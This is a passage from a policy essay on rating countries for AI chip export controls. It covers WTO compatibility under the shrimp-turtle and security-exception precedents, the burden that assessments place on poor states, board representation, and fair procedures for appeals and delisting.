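Trade law binds the states that act on a rating, but not the rater or a company that follows the rating by choice. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must treat like goods equally, whichever member they come from or go to. They have also promised not to limit trade in goods through bans, quotas or restrictive licences. If the EU licensed chips freely to the Philippines and refused them to Malaysia because of a rating, it would probably break both rules unless an exception applied. The equal-treatment rule also covers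 services such as cloud computing, though each member has chosen which service sectors to open.

The general exceptions cover measures that protect, among other things, public morals, human life and health, and exhaustible natural resources. A state that relies on them must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The nearest precedent for rating countries is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from drowning in nets. The United States extended the ban worldwide in 1996, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

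In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the American ban but found it discriminatory in practice. The United States had in effect demanded that other countries copy its own programme, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. Its certification process gave applicants no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. Washington then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and improved the procedure. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001. That is a good sign for country certification, because the judges upheld a scheme that assessed governments as well as ships once it had become fair and flexible.

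Trager and colleagues end their proposal for an International AI Organization with an appendix on whether restrictions on AI products and inputs such as chips comply with trade law. The design would be easier to defend under the shrimp rulings because members would apply the same minimum standards to everyone and developing states could get help with monitoring. The organisation could run into trouble if it insisted on its three licences, since a state might control large data centres just as well through its electricity regulator. A certifier should therefore accept any system that works equally well.

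A fixed list of names is harder to defend. In 2004 India won a case against the EU, which had given lower tariffs to 12 countries fighting the drug trade but had no criteria for adding others. The ruling concerned tariff preferences for developing countries, so it does not apply directly to chips. However, the American list similarly has no criteria for removing a country.

Governments would more likely defend chip controls under the WTO's security exception. It lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that only the state concerned can judge whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. It held that judges may check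 whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it, though Russia won on the facts. In December 2022 another panel rejected the security defence of American steel tariffs because it found no such emergency.

The security exception justifies US limits on AI chip exports to China more easily than a ban on exports to Malaysia, with which the United States has no comparable quarrel. The United States would answer that chips sent to Malaysia end up in China. A rating based on measured diversion would make that answer more convincing, so an outside rater might help the United States legally while limiting its freedom to act. The exception also covers materials meant to supply a military establishment, which might include some chips, but that would be a strange basis for a regime that covers only civilian AI.

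Losing a WTO case carries little practical risk. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing, as the United States did over steel. Malaysia might win and still not get the chips. The legal duty remains, and smaller states that depend on the WTO have more reason to respect it than the United States does.

### Who bears the burden

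One difficult case for Claim 5 is a poor country that wants one small data centre for its universities and cannot pay for an assessment. A $1 million assessment would add 10 per cent to the cost of $10 million of hardware, but only 0.02 per cent to the cost of $5 billion of hardware. A body that put every unassessed country in the worst class would punish some for being poor. Buchanan and Keohane's used-car inference is fair when a state refuses inspectors, but not when it cannot afford them.

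The body could pay for first assessments out of its general budget and label a country "unassessed" in the meantime, with individual checks on each site. Smugglers would quickly notice unassessed countries, but a cap on the number of chips each could import before its assessment would contain the risk, and universities in small countries would rarely reach the cap. These measures would cost little compared with the value of the chip trade, so the problem of unassessed countries is an argument against a badly funded rating system, not against ratings in general.

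It is harder to rate a country fairly when its score falls because of what foreigners do. For example, a Californian company may send servers to a fictitious Malaysian customer through a reseller with a Chinese parent company. Blame does not matter to a seller, since the chips are gone either way. But the people of the transit country lose investment because of crimes that they did not commit and that officials elsewhere could have prevented.

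A rater could score exposure and control separately. Exposure would measure how much smuggling is attempted through a country and would guide inspectors. Control would measure the government's response, such as how often customs officers open suspicious shipments or how quickly prosecutors act on tips. Only a poor control score would lead to lost licences. The rater should also record each case against every state whose officials could have stopped it, so a fraud run from near Los Angeles would count against American controls as well as Malaysian ones. This would be fairer, but a state with perfect officials and overwhelming smuggling would still be a dangerous place to send chips. Exporters would want an emergency limit for that situation, and they should have to call it a limit on trade instead of a judgement on the government.

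The body would probably struggle to enforce a high-risk rating against a major power. If its published criteria required developers to report their largest training runs, the United States would score worse because it revoked its reporting rule in 2025. But no other government could easily withhold chips that American companies design, and few would want to try. China would presumably refuse inspectors, and could pay friendly states to ignore its rating. FATF has faced a milder version of this problem. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either of its lists at the time.

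The objection is that binding ratings would bind only weak states, and this prediction is probably correct. Buchanan and Keohane partly answer it by arguing that powerful states usually endanger weak ones more when they act alone than when they act within an institution. Malaysia is already subject to American chip controls, and a body that also graded the United States would at least produce an embarrassing document. This reply fails if the body exempts major powers or softens their grades, because it would then make the same inequality look neutral. A state that ignores a powerful country's rating should therefore lose the right to use the ratings against others, though the exporters might not agree to such a rule.

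Finally, a rated state may have no seat on the board. If a board had 35 seats, with 10 reserved for the leading AI states and 25 rotating among 180 countries every two years, each of the 180 would serve about once in 14 years. Most would receive several ratings before they had a vote. This would give them little chance to consent, but a larger board would struggle to reach decisions.

The body could also let states participate by sending each one the draft criteria and publishing its answers to their objections, and by letting regional groups share a permanent seat. Buchanan and Keohane would ask whether an outsider can challenge the criteria as well as its own grade. A country without a seat would have more influence than a member that was always outvoted if it could persuade the body not to count rented chips as diversion.

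### What a fair procedure would need

The WTO's complaints about the shrimp ban are nearly a list of requirements for a rating body, which could meet them without becoming very slow. It would have to publish its criteria, including the indicators, weights and cut-offs, early enough for governments to change their conduct before it applied them. Publication also helps cheats, because a smuggler who knows that inspectors visit sites with more than 1,000 chips can build sites with 900. The body can publish what it measures and keep the dates and places of its inspections secret.

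Each government should then see its draft rating and the evidence behind it, and have perhaps 60 days to reply. Companies with a large stake, such as the European cloud company, should also be able to submit evidence, because their interests may differ from the state's. For example, Malaysia's ministry might concede a point about customer records that an operator could disprove. The rating body should give written reasons that answer the main objections and identify which finding determined the rating.

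Some of the evidence will be secret. After the Kadi judgment and similar criticism, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009, who examines removal requests from people on the terrorism list that included Kadi and reports on whether they should stay on it. A rating body could appoint a similar reviewer, with clearance to read intelligence and a duty to tell the country as much of the case as possible. If the reviewer cannot confirm the evidence, the body should not use it. This would let some real smugglers through, but exporting states could still act on secret evidence under their own laws and in their own names.

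People who took no part in the rating should hear any appeal and have the power to change the class. It is hard to decide whether the rating should apply during the appeal. Suppose a country imports 2,000 chips a month, 8 per cent of them are diverted, and an appeal takes six months. Suspending the rating would allow 960 chips to be diverted, while applying it would hold up 11,040 legitimate ones. A reasonable compromise would let sales continue to sites that had passed an individual check. If there is evidence of an imminent large diversion, the body could act at once, but the emergency class should lapse after, say, 90 days unless a full assessment confirms it.

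A country also needs a way off the list. The body should give it specific tasks, such as inspecting a fifth of its large data centres each year, and reassess it within a fixed time after it reports that it has finished. The reassessment would take longer than the 30 working days the EU allows for reviewing a forced labour ban, perhaps six months. Classes should also expire after a few years, so that the body has to justify keeping a country in a bad class. If a country blocks the new assessment, its old class should stay, so that it cannot get off the list by waiting.

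Help with compliance matters most where a government is willing to comply but lacks the means. A deadline for training inspectors is pointless if nobody in the country can teach them. Exporting states could pay for instructors, share lists of suspicious buyers and lend equipment that reads chip serial numbers, and the time allowed for compliance could start when the help arrives. Some governments would then delay accepting help. The body could set a latest starting date for that period, after which a country that had turned down a reasonable offer would be judged like any other.
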